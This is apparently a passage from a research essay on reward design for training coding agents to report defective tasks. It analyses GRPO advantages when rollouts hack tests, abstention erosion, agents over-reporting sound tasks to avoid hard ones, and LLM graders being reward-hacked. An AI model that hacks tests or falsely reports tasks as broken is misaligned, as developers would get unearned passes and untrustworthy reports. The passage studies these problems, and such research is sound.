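Suppose a report earns no reward. On a defective task, two of eight rollouts hack the tests and get a reward of 1, three file a report, and three fail honestly. The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO gives each hack an advantage of +0.75 and each report −0.25 before rescaling. Training therefore reinforces the hacks and discourages reports as much as honest failures. If restricted access had made the hacks impossible, all eight rewards would be 0 and this task would not discourage reports. But training would still discourage reports on sound tasks that other rollouts solve, and the agent might then learn to report less on defective tasks too.

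Some evidence suggests that training can erode a similar habit, declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct outcomes selects against this habit. It cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, averaged over two pairs of models.

Giving a fixed reward for every report creates the opposite problem. If a report always earns 0.5 and the agent solves a difficult but sound task 30% of the time, it earns more on average by reporting the task than by attempting it. As it reports more often, it gets less practice at solving such tasks. Once all eight rollouts file a report, their rewards are equal, so GRPO has no reward difference with which to discourage reporting.

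Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this trade-off in small models. A model gets a reward b for an answer that nobody checks, or a reward r for an attempt that passes a check, which it does with probability p. Attempts should survive training if

p × r > b

In one of their tests, the unchecked answer was "I don't know" and the attempts were solutions to school mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so with r = 1 the threshold for b is about 0.70. When attempts earned more reward on average, the model never ended up abstaining on most problems. When the reward for "I don't know" was sufficiently higher than the average for attempts, the model was attempting at most a fifth of the problems by the end of every run.

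The formula needs an adjustment when the unchecked answer is sometimes right. In another test, models had to say whether a program was correct, and they were rewarded for answering "correct" whether or not it was. Training on programs that really were correct also made the models more likely to call faulty programs correct. Similarly, an agent that trains on many broken tasks might become too ready to report sound ones as defective.

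A developer could make the reward for stopping depend on the difficulty of the task. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents. It gives a larger reward for refusing questions that the model seldom answers correctly, and adjusts the reward if the agent refuses too often or too rarely. This makes sense when the agent lacks knowledge, but it would be a poor way to reward defect reports. A low success rate can mean that a task is broken or merely that it is hard, and rewarding reports on hard tasks would let an agent avoid the work.

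Checking the reports would address this more directly. A developer could plant known defects in some tasks, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and reward only reports that describe the defect correctly, so a false report on a sound task would earn nothing. Gomez already compares reports with a list of known defects, but only to measure their accuracy. A genuine report of an unknown defect would also earn nothing until a person confirmed it. If a language model graded the reports, it could become another target for reward hacking.

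OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company gives no results, so it is unclear whether such rewards can teach agents to report broken tasks without also teaching them to avoid hard ones.
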